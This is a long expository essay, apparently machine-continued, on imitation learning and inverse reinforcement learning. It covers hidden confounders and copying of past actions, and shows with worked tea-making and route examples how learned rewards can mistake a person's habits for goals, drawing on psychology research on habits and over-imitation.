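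A real pilot may also be avoiding a no-fly zone that the learner has no map of. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2026) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* that such hidden influences need different treatment from wind. The policy should infer the no-fly zone from the flight so far, because the pilot acted on it, but should leave out the wind's effect, which she did not choose. Their target is the expert's expected action given the history h, with the wind's contribution removed.

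They assume that the unseen noise averages zero and that it is independent of its own value k steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as the instrument. Their algorithm, DML-IL, looks for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

which means that its errors average zero whatever happened up to k steps ago. They prove a limit on how far the policy can fall short of the expert. The limit depends on how much the history reveals about what the expert saw, how strong the instrument is, and how much the noise disturbs the policy in use. In a toy airline-pricing task and three simulated robots, they report strong performance against earlier causal methods.

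The weak point is k, which the user has to supply and generally cannot verify from data. If k is too small, the instrument still contains the disturbance, and if k is too large, the instrument is only weakly related to the present. In the drone model, the instrument's covariance with the current distance halves with every extra second, from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75.

### When the sensor changes

Sometimes the learner has a noisy measurement of what the demonstrator noticed. For example, a driver feels that the road is icy, while the recording contains readings from a wheel-slip sensor that is often wrong. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) assume that the demonstrator's rule stays the same even if the sensor or the environment changes. A clone that uses the sensor goes wrong when a new sensor has different errors, but one that ignores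 it also goes wrong when the link between the visible situation and the ice changes.

Their alternative is the action the demonstrator would take most often if someone set the visible situation regardless of what the learner cannot see. Suppose 20 percent of all driving is on ice, and a driver who is 40 meters from an obstacle brakes only on ice. Cautious drivers are often at that distance on ice, so 60 percent of the recorded moments at 40 meters are icy. A clone that sees only the distance therefore brakes at 40 meters. If someone placed the car there regardless of the road, the driver would brake 20 percent of the time, so the alternative policy does not brake.

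The learner never observes the ice, so it has to get to 20 percent indirectly. Bo and Ghassami use two proxies, the sensor reading and the previous visible situation. Suppose the sensor fires on 90 percent of icy steps, 10 percent of dry ones, and 26 percent overall. At 40 meters, when the car was slow a moment earlier, the sensor fires 74 percent of the time and the driver brakes 80 percent of the time. When the car was fast, those figures are 34 and 30 percent. The line through these two points is braking = 1.25 × firing − 0.125, which gives 0.20 at the overall firing rate of 0.26. The learner can calculate this without observing the ice or knowing the sensor's error rates, but only if both proxies carry enough information about the hidden variable.

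The method, CausIL, stayed accurate in simulations where the sensor or the environment changed, while the clones got worse. In a second test, Bo and Ghassami used real vital signs from intensive care and treated the blood lactate level as the hidden variable. CausIL again had lower error, and the clone that used the noisy measurement got much worse when the measurement changed. The doctors' decisions were simulated, though, because the dataset does not include treatments.

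The drawback of this robustness is that, in the example, the policy does not brake at 40 meters even when the sensor fires, which is the wrong choice on ice. Bo and Ghassami show that plain cloning minimizes imitation error when conditions stay as they were in training. Giving up the sensor helps only if its errors are likely to change a lot.

### Feedback or hidden causes

Spencer and colleagues attribute the copying of past actions, which they call latching, to feedback. If they are right, latching should shrink with more varied data and more flexible models, and it should not occur in single-step decisions. A failure caused by hidden information should persist in all these cases, as it does in the one-step route choice.

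Researchers who blame hidden information look for the right inputs or an instrumental variable, while those who blame feedback train the policy on the situations its own actions lead to. Spencer and colleagues describe what this training requires in three regimes. When the model can represent the expert exactly, more recordings are enough. When it can't, and the policy reaches situations the demonstrator never visited, only further queries to the expert will help. In the intermediate "Goldilocks" regime, the model is imperfect but the demonstrator has visited every situation the policy will reach, even if only rarely.

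ALICE is a family of methods for this middle regime that need a simulator but no further help from the expert. One version runs the policy in the simulator and weights each recorded step by how often the policy reaches that situation, divided by how often the demonstrator does. If standing still at a green light makes up 1 in 1,000 recorded steps, but a stuck policy spends half its time there, each of those recorded steps counts 500 times as much. Training then heavily penalizes the rule "if stopped, stay stopped".

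In theory, the gain can be large. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, the policy errs on 2 percent of them, and it reaches any situation at most five times as often as the demonstrator does. Plain cloning could then make up to 100 mistakes in a run, while ALICE could make about 20 if it estimates the ratios perfectly. But on the standard benchmarks, plain cloning usually performed within the expert's margin of error, which left ALICE little to improve. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks.

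If the policy's camera cannot make out the traffic light, the recorded moments before a red light and a green light look the same, and reweighting cannot separate them. It is therefore useful for an engineer to check whether the missing information is anywhere in the input. In the robot experiments of Wen and colleagues, two sets of joint positions give a good estimate of the hidden velocities. The feedback account fits that case well, and there's no strong reason to think the copying would persist with unlimited data. The account fits the wind-blown ant badly, because the uncorrected methods included practice in the environment, which addresses feedback, and they still scored zero once the wind changed.

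*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), by the same group as the work on persistent noise, connects the two accounts. It treats covariate shift as a consequence of missing context, and proves that interaction with the environment is both necessary and sufficient to prevent latching. Offline remedies such as the adversary can still help, as the rewards above show, but without that guarantee. Shao and colleagues obtain the paper's performance bound as a special case of their own. Their bound includes a term for what the expert saw that the history does not reveal, and interaction does not remove this term.

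### Long histories in recent robot policies

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) list among the unexplained phenomena of robot learning that a history can make a policy worse even though it adds information. They cite a 2026 study for this, alongside the papers by de Haan and colleagues and Wen and colleagues. This is evidence that the problem persists, but weaker evidence that policies are copying past actions, since extra inputs can do harm in other ways. Predicting each action from the ones before it, as Wen and colleagues did, would help to show whether current robots copy.

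One of Park and Levine's own experiments bears on the dispute over feedback. They wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm much as people do, with smooth motions and plans that the current state does not reveal, and trained policies on an endless stream of fresh demonstrations from these programs. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once, half a second of movement, worked. A shortage of data cannot explain the failure. It could come from the demonstrator's hidden plan or from compounding errors, since a policy that chooses more often has more chances to go wrong. But Park and Levine cite another 2026 result that counts against compounding errors. In that work, a policy that still chose at every step, but from an older observation, did as well on human demonstrations as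 one that committed to several actions.

A long history doesn't always hurt a cloned policy. In the large ant maze of *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, most methods did best with one to ten past steps. With 100 steps, the methods that learn values through practice failed, but cloning still worked. The inputs didn't include the compass, however, so the test doesn't show what a long history does when it contains a misleading cue.

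Committing to many actions at once may also make copying the last action less useful during training. In the braking example, the driver keeps his foot on the pedal for ten steps on average, so his last action predicts the next one very well but predicts the one 25 steps later poorly.

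## How a habit acquires weight in a learned reward

A reward learner can absorb a habit even though it doesn't copy actions one by one and so has no last action to repeat. The standard methods infer what a person wants from what she does more often than chance would predict, and a habit is something she does almost every time. The woman in the tea recordings nearly always reaches for the kettle with her left hand, and a short calculation shows how a learned reward can give more weight to using that hand than to making tea.

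### Matching feature counts

These methods treat each recording as a path through a series of situations and describe it by a list of features. For making tea, one feature might be 1 if the path ends with a hot cup and 0 if it doesn't, and another might be 1 if she lifts the kettle with her left hand and 0 if she doesn't. The reward of a path is the weighted sum θ · f, where f is the list of features and θ is the list of weights the methods learn.

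Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed looking for a policy whose average features match the demonstrator's. Two policies with the same average features earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. A policy that matches the demonstrator's averages therefore does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, even if nobody knows them. Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward function.

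Many different policies can match the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by taking the most even probability distribution over paths that still has the right averages. That distribution is a softmax:

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. The learner chooses the weights that maximize the probability of the demonstrations. The slope of the demonstrations' average log-probability with respect to each weight is the feature's average in the demonstrations minus its average under the model.

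Suppose all the weights start at zero, so the model gives every available path the same probability. If half of those paths use the left hand and the woman uses it 99 percent of the time, the slope for the left-hand weight is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so the weight rises. It stops rising when the model gives left-hand paths a total probability of 99 percent. The calculation uses only how often a feature occurs, so it treats a habit and a wish alike.

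A later version, maximum causal entropy, deals better with actions that have random results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation in the field at the time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists who study sequences of decisions arrived at the same softmax independently. In the economists' version, people always choose their best option and seem random only because the observer can't see everything that influences them. On that reading, a woman who uses her left hand 99 times out of 100 preferred it every time but one, when something the observer couldn't see made the right hand more attractive.

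### A reward that prefers the hand to the tea

Suppose the woman records 100 attempts. She makes tea in 98 of them and uses her left hand in 99. Success doesn't depend on the hand, and the learner's model allows success or failure with either one, giving four possible combinations. The weight θ on success satisfies exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)) = 0.98, so it is ln 49, or 3.89. For the left hand, the same equation with 0.99 gives ln 99, or 4.60.

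| Path | Learned reward | Probability in her kitchen | Probability when the left hand cannot succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, left hand | 8.49 | 97.02% | not available |
| No tea, left hand | 4.60 | 1.98% | 66.4% |
| Tea, right hand | 3.89 | 0.98% | 32.9% |
| No tea, right hand | 0 | 0.02% | 0.7% |

In her kitchen, the softmax policy makes tea 98 percent of the time, as she does. The reward is already higher for failing with the left hand than for succeeding with the right, but this hardly matters as long as the best path uses the left hand and succeeds.

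Suppose a lit stove stands between the robot's left arm and the kettle, so every left-handed attempt fails. The softmax policy makes a failed left-handed attempt 66 percent of the time, or 67 percent if its only other option is to make tea right-handed. A policy that always takes the highest reward never makes tea. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't help, because no policy in this kitchen can match both of the woman's averages.

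With 95 left-handed recordings instead of 99, the weight on using the left hand falls to ln 19, or 2.94. A policy that maximizes the reward would now switch hands and make tea, but the softmax policy would still use the left hand and fail 28 percent of the time.

In this model, a habit gets more weight than the goal whenever the person keeps to the habit more reliably than she succeeds, so difficult tasks are especially risky. If she managed a tricky recipe on 80 of 100 attempts, success would get a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39, and any independent habit she kept to more than 80 percent of the time would get more.

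### What counts as chance

The weight on a habit depends on which alternatives the learner assumes were available. If nine out of ten possible ways of making tea in a cramped kitchen use the left hand, 99 left-handed recordings out of 100 are less surprising, and the weight falls from ln 99 to ln 11 (2.40). If the woman's right hand is holding the phone that films her, she has no right-handed options, so her use of the left hand is no evidence of what she wants. A learner that wrongly includes right-handed paths would mistake this constraint for a strong preference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors in the assumed set of options can be catastrophic.

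The probability expected by chance also depends on where the model applies the softmax. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two places. The third splits off at the first junction, and the other two split later. Their model applies the softmax to whole routes, so each has a probability of one third. Some earlier models apply it at each junction, which gives the third route 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. If a driver used all three equally often, these earlier models would give the third route a weight of −ln 2, or −0.69, as if she disliked it, although she has no preference.

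The recordings don't always determine a separate weight for a feature that occurs more often than chance. Steam rises from every hot cup, so it appears in the same 98 recordings as success. If the two features coincide on every available path, the recordings determine only the sum of their weights, 3.89, and the learner can divide it between them in any way. Use of the left hand varies independently of the other features, so the recordings determine its weight separately, at 4.60.

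An engineer could keep the hand from getting any weight by leaving it out of the feature list. But that means deciding in advance that the hand doesn't matter, when the learner was supposed to determine whether it does. Leaving out the position of the kettle's handle would be wrong for a woman who actually wants it on the left.

### More recordings make the wrong weights more certain

With 100 recordings, the weight on the hand exceeds the weight on success by 0.70, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the data are only weak evidence about which weight is larger. With 10,000 recordings in the same proportions, the difference is still 0.70 but the standard error is 0.12, which leaves almost no doubt, within this model, that the weight on the hand is larger.

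If she uses her left hand in every recording, the model's left-handed share stays below 100 percent at any finite weight, so the slope never reaches zero. In practice, engineers limit the weights with a penalty. Ziebart and colleagues mention one that amounts to letting the model's averages differ slightly from the demonstrator's, by an amount that depends on how uncertain those averages are.

If the tolerance is 0.05 with 100 recordings and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, a demonstrator who always uses the left hand gives that habit a weight of ln 19, or 2.94. With 10,000 recordings the tolerance is 0.005 and the weight is 5.29, and with a million the weight is 7.60. If 98 percent of the recordings show success, the weight on success rises from 2.59 with 100 recordings to 3.66 with 10,000, then levels off just below 3.9. The penalty delays the problem but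 doesn't prevent it, because the gap between the habit's weight and the goal's weight grows with the number of recordings.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a model that predicts the fastest route. The feature weights are better evidence of which routes drivers will take than of what they want, because the GPS records look the same whether drivers avoid a turn out of habit or because it is dangerous. The difference would matter for one use that Ziebart and colleagues suggest, recommending routes to a person after passively observing her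 driving.

The method has since been applied to far more than 25 drivers. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fit to 110 million trips, which is to their knowledge the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. With that many trips, the sampling error in the weight of any common feature is tiny, so the model would estimate the weight of a custom that most travelers share very precisely.

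### The rule that whatever varies least matters most

Robotics has an older way of finding the point of a demonstration, which is to look for whatever stays the same across repetitions. Welschehold, Abdo and colleagues (2019), in *Combined Task and Action Learning from Human Demonstrations for Mobile Manipulation Applications*, cite earlier work by Niekum and colleagues that describes each skill relative to the most consistent reference frame. Their own system learns tasks such as arranging objects on a table. It scores a final arrangement by the relative positions of each pair of objects, and it weights each pair by

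1 / (ε + H)

where H is the entropy of the pair's relative position across the demonstrations, a measure of how much it varies. The small constant ε keeps the weights positive and finite. Welschehold and colleagues state the assumption openly: relations that matter more vary less.

The rule makes sense when people are more consistent about what matters than about the rest. But a steady habit also varies very little, while a goal can often be met by a range of outcomes. Suppose the woman puts the cup down at a distance from the kettle that varies with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, because the spout reaches it anywhere in that range. Out of habit, she lays the spoon beside the cup with a standard deviation of half a centimeter. If these distances follow bell curves, their entropies are 2.11 and 0.73. With ε at 0.01, the cup's distance from the kettle gets a weight of 0.47 and the spoon's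 distance from the cup gets 1.36, nearly three times as much.

The size of this advantage depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. In meters, both entropies are negative, and the formula for ε gives the most consistent pair a weight of exactly 100. The spoon then counts about 140 times as much as the cup.

Maximum entropy gives the same ranking. If the reward penalizes squared distance from the usual position, the penalty must be 1/(2σ²) per square centimeter to match the observed spread, where σ is the standard deviation. That is 2 for the spoon and 0.125 for the cup.

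Demonstrations from several people would weaken the rule's preference for a personal habit, but not for a convention they share. Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications*, observe that demonstrators often bring unspoken biases from other, possibly unrelated tasks. Their method, which they illustrate with the pepper-shaker task described earlier, has no separate category for habits whose absence nobody would mind.

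### Why behavior alone cannot separate a goal from a habit

Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describes a broader ambiguity, in which the same behavior can be optimal for many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes any behavior optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that best distinguishes the observed behavior from worse alternatives. In the tea example, this favors a reward that also credits using the left hand, because making tea right-handed would be just as good if only the tea counted.

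Some of this ambiguity disappears when the person acts in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a kind that can remain. They divide behavior into a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into actions, including the person's mistakes and biases. The learner sees only the policy π = p(R). For any reward and any policy, some planner maps the reward to the policy, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward is.

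Three extreme explanations therefore fit any behavior. The person may want nothing and act as she does anyway. She may want to do exactly what she does at every moment. Or she may want the opposite and always choose the worst option by her own standards. In the tea example, everything she does is a habit under the first explanation and a goal under the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both planner and reward. Any complete explanation has to reproduce the woman's whole policy, and the three extreme ones add only a few lines to it, so they are close to the shortest possible. A sensible explanation also has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Its opposite is barely longer, since reversing it takes little more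 than two minus signs. The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and the argument that sensible explanations are longer is qualitative. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or how rational they are that observation can't supply.

It is tempting to dismiss this as a puzzle, since nobody thinks the woman is trying to avoid tea. Any reasonable assumption excludes the third explanation. Habits are a harder case because both of the competing explanations are reasonable. In one model, she values tea at 3.89 and her left hand at 4.60, and she chooses by softmax. In another, she values only tea, but habit makes a left-handed path 99 times as likely to come to her as a right-handed one:

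P(path) ∝ q(hand) · exp(3.89 · success), with q(left) = 0.99 and q(right) = 0.01

Since ln(0.99 / 0.01) is also 4.60, the two models give every path the same probability. If the habit is equally strong in every kitchen, the models also agree in all of them, including the one with the stove, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. But a robot that optimizes the first reward uses its left hand and fails to make tea, while one that optimizes the second uses its right hand and succeeds.

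To separate the models, a learner needs an assumption about how habits differ from wishes, such as that a habit stops after a few failures. Psychological evidence can support such an assumption, and a well-chosen test can then rely on it.

### Models of how people err

The softmax model assumes that people make mistakes at random and make worse mistakes less often. But habits are not random, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated suboptimal actions mislead a learner that assumes random errors, because it treats the repetition as evidence of a preference.

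Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replace some of the noise with systematic errors. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior well and still miss what he values. Their model allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away might shrink by a factor of 1/(1 + d). Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. But he prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because those feel like $3.44 and $3.23 today.

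In one test, a simulated person eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model that does not allow for this kind of inconsistency infers that he prefers donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe and gave in to temptation when he passed close to the donuts. When 120 people rated explanations for such routes, they also gave the highest ratings to those involving temptation.

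This explains the smoker's behavior if each cigarette brings pleasure now and harm later, but it doesn't explain the use of the left hand. Lifting the kettle takes the same time with either hand, so discounting affects both options equally, and a ratio of 99 to 1 still requires a difference of 4.60 in value at the same noise level. A false belief could explain the ratio, such as thinking her right hand would spill the water. The robot would then be right to switch hands, but only because the model had attributed to her a belief she doesn't hold.

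Other researchers have modeled different errors. Skalse and Abate describe models of attitudes to risk, but these don't help with a choice that involves no gamble. They also cite a study by Chan and colleagues that combined many models from behavioral psychology and found that a more accurate model of behavior leads to a more accurate reward. In the tea example, a learner would benefit only if one of the models included habits. Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect a perfectly accurate model of behavior.

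A learner can estimate a person's errors on tasks where the right answer is known, rather than assuming a list of biases. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, did this with 34 people who corrected the steering of a simulated car on its way to an orange ball. The method was designed for people who react late or turn the wheel too far. On 12 calibration runs, a planner calculated the ideal steering, and a network learned how each person's corrections differed from it. Adjusting for these differences improved the corrections by 63 percent.

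This method does cover habits, at least those that carry over from one task to another, as Schrum and colleagues assume habits do. It works because the experimenters already knew the goal, so the network could treat any departure from the planner's route as style. If the woman always turns the kettle's handle to the left and the planner is given only the goal of making tea, the network would treat the turn as style too, even if she wants the handle there.

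Habitual and goal-directed behavior are hard to tell apart by observation alone, even for researchers who want to reproduce habits. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), which describes simulated people whose daily routines include habits, therefore takes 571 instances from sources that study habits explicitly, such as psychological experiments and questionnaires, and pairs each with a cue that triggers it. A reward learner could use such a collection to estimate which regularities are likely to be habits, but it would still have to learn whether a particular person cares about the result, such as which way a handle points.

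## How observers tell a habit from a goal

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making an action's outcome worse and checking whether the action stops. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes the standard test, called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to perform an action for a reward. The experimenter then spoils the reward while the action is unavailable, for example by pairing the food with a toxin. When the animal can act again, no food arrives, so it can't learn during the test that the action now leads to something bad. An animal acting for the food should stop, so if it carries on, the food's current value apparently isn't driving the action.

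*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) summarizes a study in which Adams ran this test on rats that pressed a lever for food. Once the food had become associated with illness, moderately trained rats stopped pressing, while extensively trained rats continued. A common explanation is that animals and people choose actions in two ways. Planning uses a model of what each action leads to, so it adjusts as soon as an outcome loses value. Habit relies on a stored average of the rewards from each action, which changes only after the animal acts and experiences the new result. Planning takes more time and effort, and habit seems to take over as the stored averages become accurate.

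*The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, a 2021 study of mice, found a similar pattern. Briefly trained mice reduced their pressing for the devalued reward, but extensively trained mice did not. However, the extensively trained mice pressed less overall, which left less room for a drop.

Eder and Dignath warn that the test is less conclusive than these results suggest. Many studies find that actions stay sensitive to their outcomes even after extensive training. An animal that keeps pressing may also be checking whether the food has really stopped, or may still like it a little. The strength of the devaluation matters too. In one experiment, people pressed keys to earn red or yellow lemonade, and pressed more for a lemonade when they saw its symbol. The experimenters then made one lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink their earnings right after each round, the symbol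 for the spoiled lemonade no longer prompted them to work for it. When they took their earnings home in bottles, the symbol lost its effect in the first round but regained it in the second. Eder and Dignath conclude that persistence is not built into habits and depends on how strongly a person exerts control over her own actions.

The woman in the tea recordings might therefore pour in slightly sour milk out of habit but stop if the milk had curdled. It is harder to test why she lifts the kettle with her left hand, because doing so has no separate outcome to spoil. Someone would have to make the left hand the worse choice, for example by turning the handle to the right.

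### What people assume about each other

Gershman and colleagues tested whether observers allow for habits when they predict what someone will do. They showed 264 adults a map with an agent's routes between work and home. The agent took the shorter of two routes twice in one group and eight times in the other, and participants predicted each trip before seeing it. Then a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94 percent predicted that the agent would take it, compared with 86 percent after eight trips. Repetition made participants less likely to predict the shortcut, but most people in both groups expected the agent to plan its route.

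The researchers then told everyone that the agent had kept to the old route and asked why. Habit came up in 43 percent of the explanations after two trips and 57 percent after eight. This count is broad, since it includes answers with words like "always" and "usual", which could also describe someone who simply likes the old route.

Real travelers may rely on habit more than these observers expected. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people, after nine repetitions, overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened later. They call this circumstantial evidence that people underestimate habits, because nobody measured how often a real commuter would miss this particular shortcut.

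Watching the same trip eight times could also have made participants expect it again. In a follow-up, 51 people instead read about Bob, who had commuted for between 5 and 100 days before a shortcut opened. The instructions said that Bob might miss it out of habit and that the strength of the habit might change with the number of trips. The estimated probability that he would miss it rose from about 0.3 after 5 days to about 0.5, where it leveled off. Those instructions make the rise unsurprising, and the effect nearly disappeared when another 33 people read a version that didn't mention habits. The average correlation between the number of days and the estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.06, which was not significantly different from zero. People evidently have a concept of habit, but they may not use it when thinking about routes unless they are reminded of it.

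They used it more readily for a door knob. In this story, a man starting a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counterclockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counterclockwise. In the second case, people thought he would probably jam the door despite the warning.

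Timing and distraction also changed the predictions. For a man used to counterclockwise knobs, the average prediction was 33 if he was late for a meeting and acted at once, and 64 if he arrived early and hesitated. Hesitation made no difference for a man whose habit was correct. In another version, people expected more mistakes if he was thinking hard about a meeting with his boss, especially if he was used to turning knobs the wrong way. These judgments agree with laboratory findings that people rely more on habit when they act quickly or are distracted.

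Another 41 people read that he had turned the knob the wrong way, trapping a co-worker in the office all day, and that his knobs at home turned that way. Of these, 32 blamed habit, 8 called it an accident, and only one thought he wanted to trap the co-worker. If he did it every morning, a reward learner might infer a reward for jamming the door. The participants had been told about his knobs at home, but recordings from a single office would not include that information.

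Gershman and colleagues suggest that people notice their own planning more than their habits because planning takes conscious attention. If that makes them see too much planning in others, it could affect the labels they give a learner. Someone who watches the tea videos and writes down the goal of each step might record a goal for a step that has none.

### Why persistence is ambiguous

Bob may keep to the old route out of habit or because he likes the view. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their first experiment, since seeing more trips could make observers more confident that the agent prefers the route.

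Bob's choice of the old route is only weak evidence that he prefers it. Suppose habit and preference are equally likely explanations beforehand. On an ordinary evening, a driver with a strong habit takes the old route 80 percent of the time, and one who prefers it takes it 95 percent of the time. Seeing Bob on the old route then raises the probability of a preference only from 50 to 54 percent. If he doesn't know about the shortcut, he would take the old route either way, so the probability stays at 50 percent.

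Now suppose someone tells Bob about the shortcut that morning and reminds him before he leaves, when he has time to think. A driver with only a habit might now take the old route 10 percent of the time, while one who prefers it would still take it 95 percent of the time. If Bob takes the old route, the probability that he prefers it is 90 percent. If he takes the shortcut, the probability that he had only a habit is 95 percent.

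In a fair test, the observer would tell the woman with the kettle in advance that the handle will be on the right and let her begin without hurry. If she still reaches across with her left hand, she probably has a reason, such as a sore right wrist. A surprise change in the middle of a busy morning would be a poor test, because she might reach across out of habit. The change also shouldn't make reaching across too difficult or dangerous, because people then give up even things they want. With a lit stove in the way, she would probably switch hands even if she preferred her left.

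Asking her is often easier, though the wording matters. People may not notice their habits, so if someone asks why she uses her left hand, she could invent a reason. It is safer to ask whether she would mind if the robot used its right gripper, because she can answer that without knowing why she uses her left hand. Some algorithms choose such tests and questions automatically.

### Copying steps that do nothing

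Human learners also keep steps that a task doesn't need. In an experiment by Horner and Whiten, three- and four-year-olds watched someone use both necessary and unnecessary steps on a transparent puzzle box, and they copied both. Chimpanzees skipped the unnecessary steps. Psychologists call the children's behavior over-imitation. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, report that later studies found it in adults and across cultures, but not in other apes.

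Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, describe three explanations for why children copy useless steps. Children may wrongly believe the step is necessary, which psychologists also call causal confusion. They may want to be like the person they are watching, or they may think the step is part of the way to do the task. A child who copies the woman's left-handed lift might think the kettle won't pour otherwise, which is a mistake about causes. If the child instead thinks this is the proper way to make tea, the child is closer to mistaking a habit for part of the goal.

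In an experiment by Frick and colleagues, French and Serbian children had to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to get a toy out of a jar. Some of those who failed then saw an adult loop a piece of string around the jar before bending the pipe cleaner. A third of these children copied the loop, although the string was a separate object that did nothing to free the toy.

*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) provides the best evidence against the view that children copy useless steps only because they think the steps are needed. The study used simple, familiar objects so that children aged five to eight would understand how they worked. In one task, an adult unclipped a box, needlessly tapped the lid twice, and took out a toy duck. The experimenter then asked each child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Of 94 children,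 62 percent copied at least one useless step over five such tasks. Older children copied more, although they should understand causes better. Children who watched a live adult copied 2.9 useless steps on average, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video.

Afterward, the children rated each step from sensible to silly. Those who had copied a useless step rated it sillier than those who had left it out, which suggests that many of them knew it was pointless. But the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and because the children had already tried the tasks, copying a tap on the lid and seeing nothing happen could have made the tap seem silly.

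Schleihauf and Hoehl think both kinds of explanation are partly right. In their experiment, five-year-olds watched an adult clap, push a lever, tap a rod on her palm, and press a button before using the rod to pull a marble from a transparent box. Only the last step was necessary. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that children copied a useless step 43.6 percent of the time at first, but only 17.7 percent after a second adult had retrieved the marble without the useless steps. Children copied steps that touched the box far more often than those that didn't (55.8 percent against 9.6 percent). A wish to be like the adult doesn't easily explain this difference, because she performed both kinds of step.

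According to Schleihauf and Hoehl, children first copy anything that looks useful without much thought, and social motives matter once they see another way. The study's support for the role of social motives is weak. The adults had earlier acted out a scene in which one tore up a colleague's picture and the other comforted the colleague, but the predicted difference in how much copying dropped was not significant. Some of the apparent copying was also play. Half of the 28 children who had seen no demonstration pushed the lever, though only three pressed the button.

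This kind of copying can keep a convention going even if everyone has forgotten its purpose or it never had one. If the people in the woman's town learned to make tea by watching their parents, they could all share a useless step. The children's ratings suggest that knowing a step is physically useless isn't enough to decide whether to copy it. A robot that fully understood the physics of making tea would still need to know whether anyone cares when the milk is added.

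### Comparing a demonstration with other possible plans

Some robot systems infer goals much as the observers of Bob did, by considering what a sensible person would have done. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. She may have wanted the crackers in storage, or they may have been in the way of the bowl. A system that uses only the list of actions, or only the final scene, cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

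The method compares the box's path with the shortest path that would have served each purpose. For a possible purpose g, it calculates

P(path | g) ∝ exp(−C(path) − C*(end → g)) / exp(−C*(start → g))

where C is the cost of the observed path and C* is the cost of the cheapest path that achieves g from the given position. If the box already satisfies g at the end, C*(end → g) is zero, and the score depends only on how much effort the person wasted.

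Suppose she moves the box 60 centimeters, and every 10 centimeters takes one unit of effort. Clearing a path for the bowl required only 20 centimeters, and reaching the storage area required 50. If her goal was to clear the path, she wasted four units, and that explanation scores exp(−4), or 0.018. If her goal was to store the crackers, she wasted one unit, and that explanation scores exp(−1), or 0.37, about 20 times as much. The system therefore infers that she wanted the crackers in storage. If reaching the storage area had required only 10 centimeters and clearing the path had required 50, it would infer that she was only making room.

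Huang and colleagues tested the method on 96 videos of people cooking soup or spam in a mock kitchen, where a box or bottle blocked one of the steps. In some of the 24 tasks, moving that object was part of the goal. The method recovered the complete goal in 47 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for the best competing method and 29 percent for a version that didn't account for whether an object was in the way. In one video, the person moved a sugar box while cooking spam, but a robot that then cooked the spam in a real kitchen left the box alone because it was already out of the way.

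This reasoning separates a goal from a means to another goal, not from a habit. If the person always pushes the crackers to the back of the storage area out of habit, the method treats the extra distance as evidence that she wants them there. The method also assumes that demonstrators try to make their goals clear through their movements, which someone who films her chores for pay may not do.

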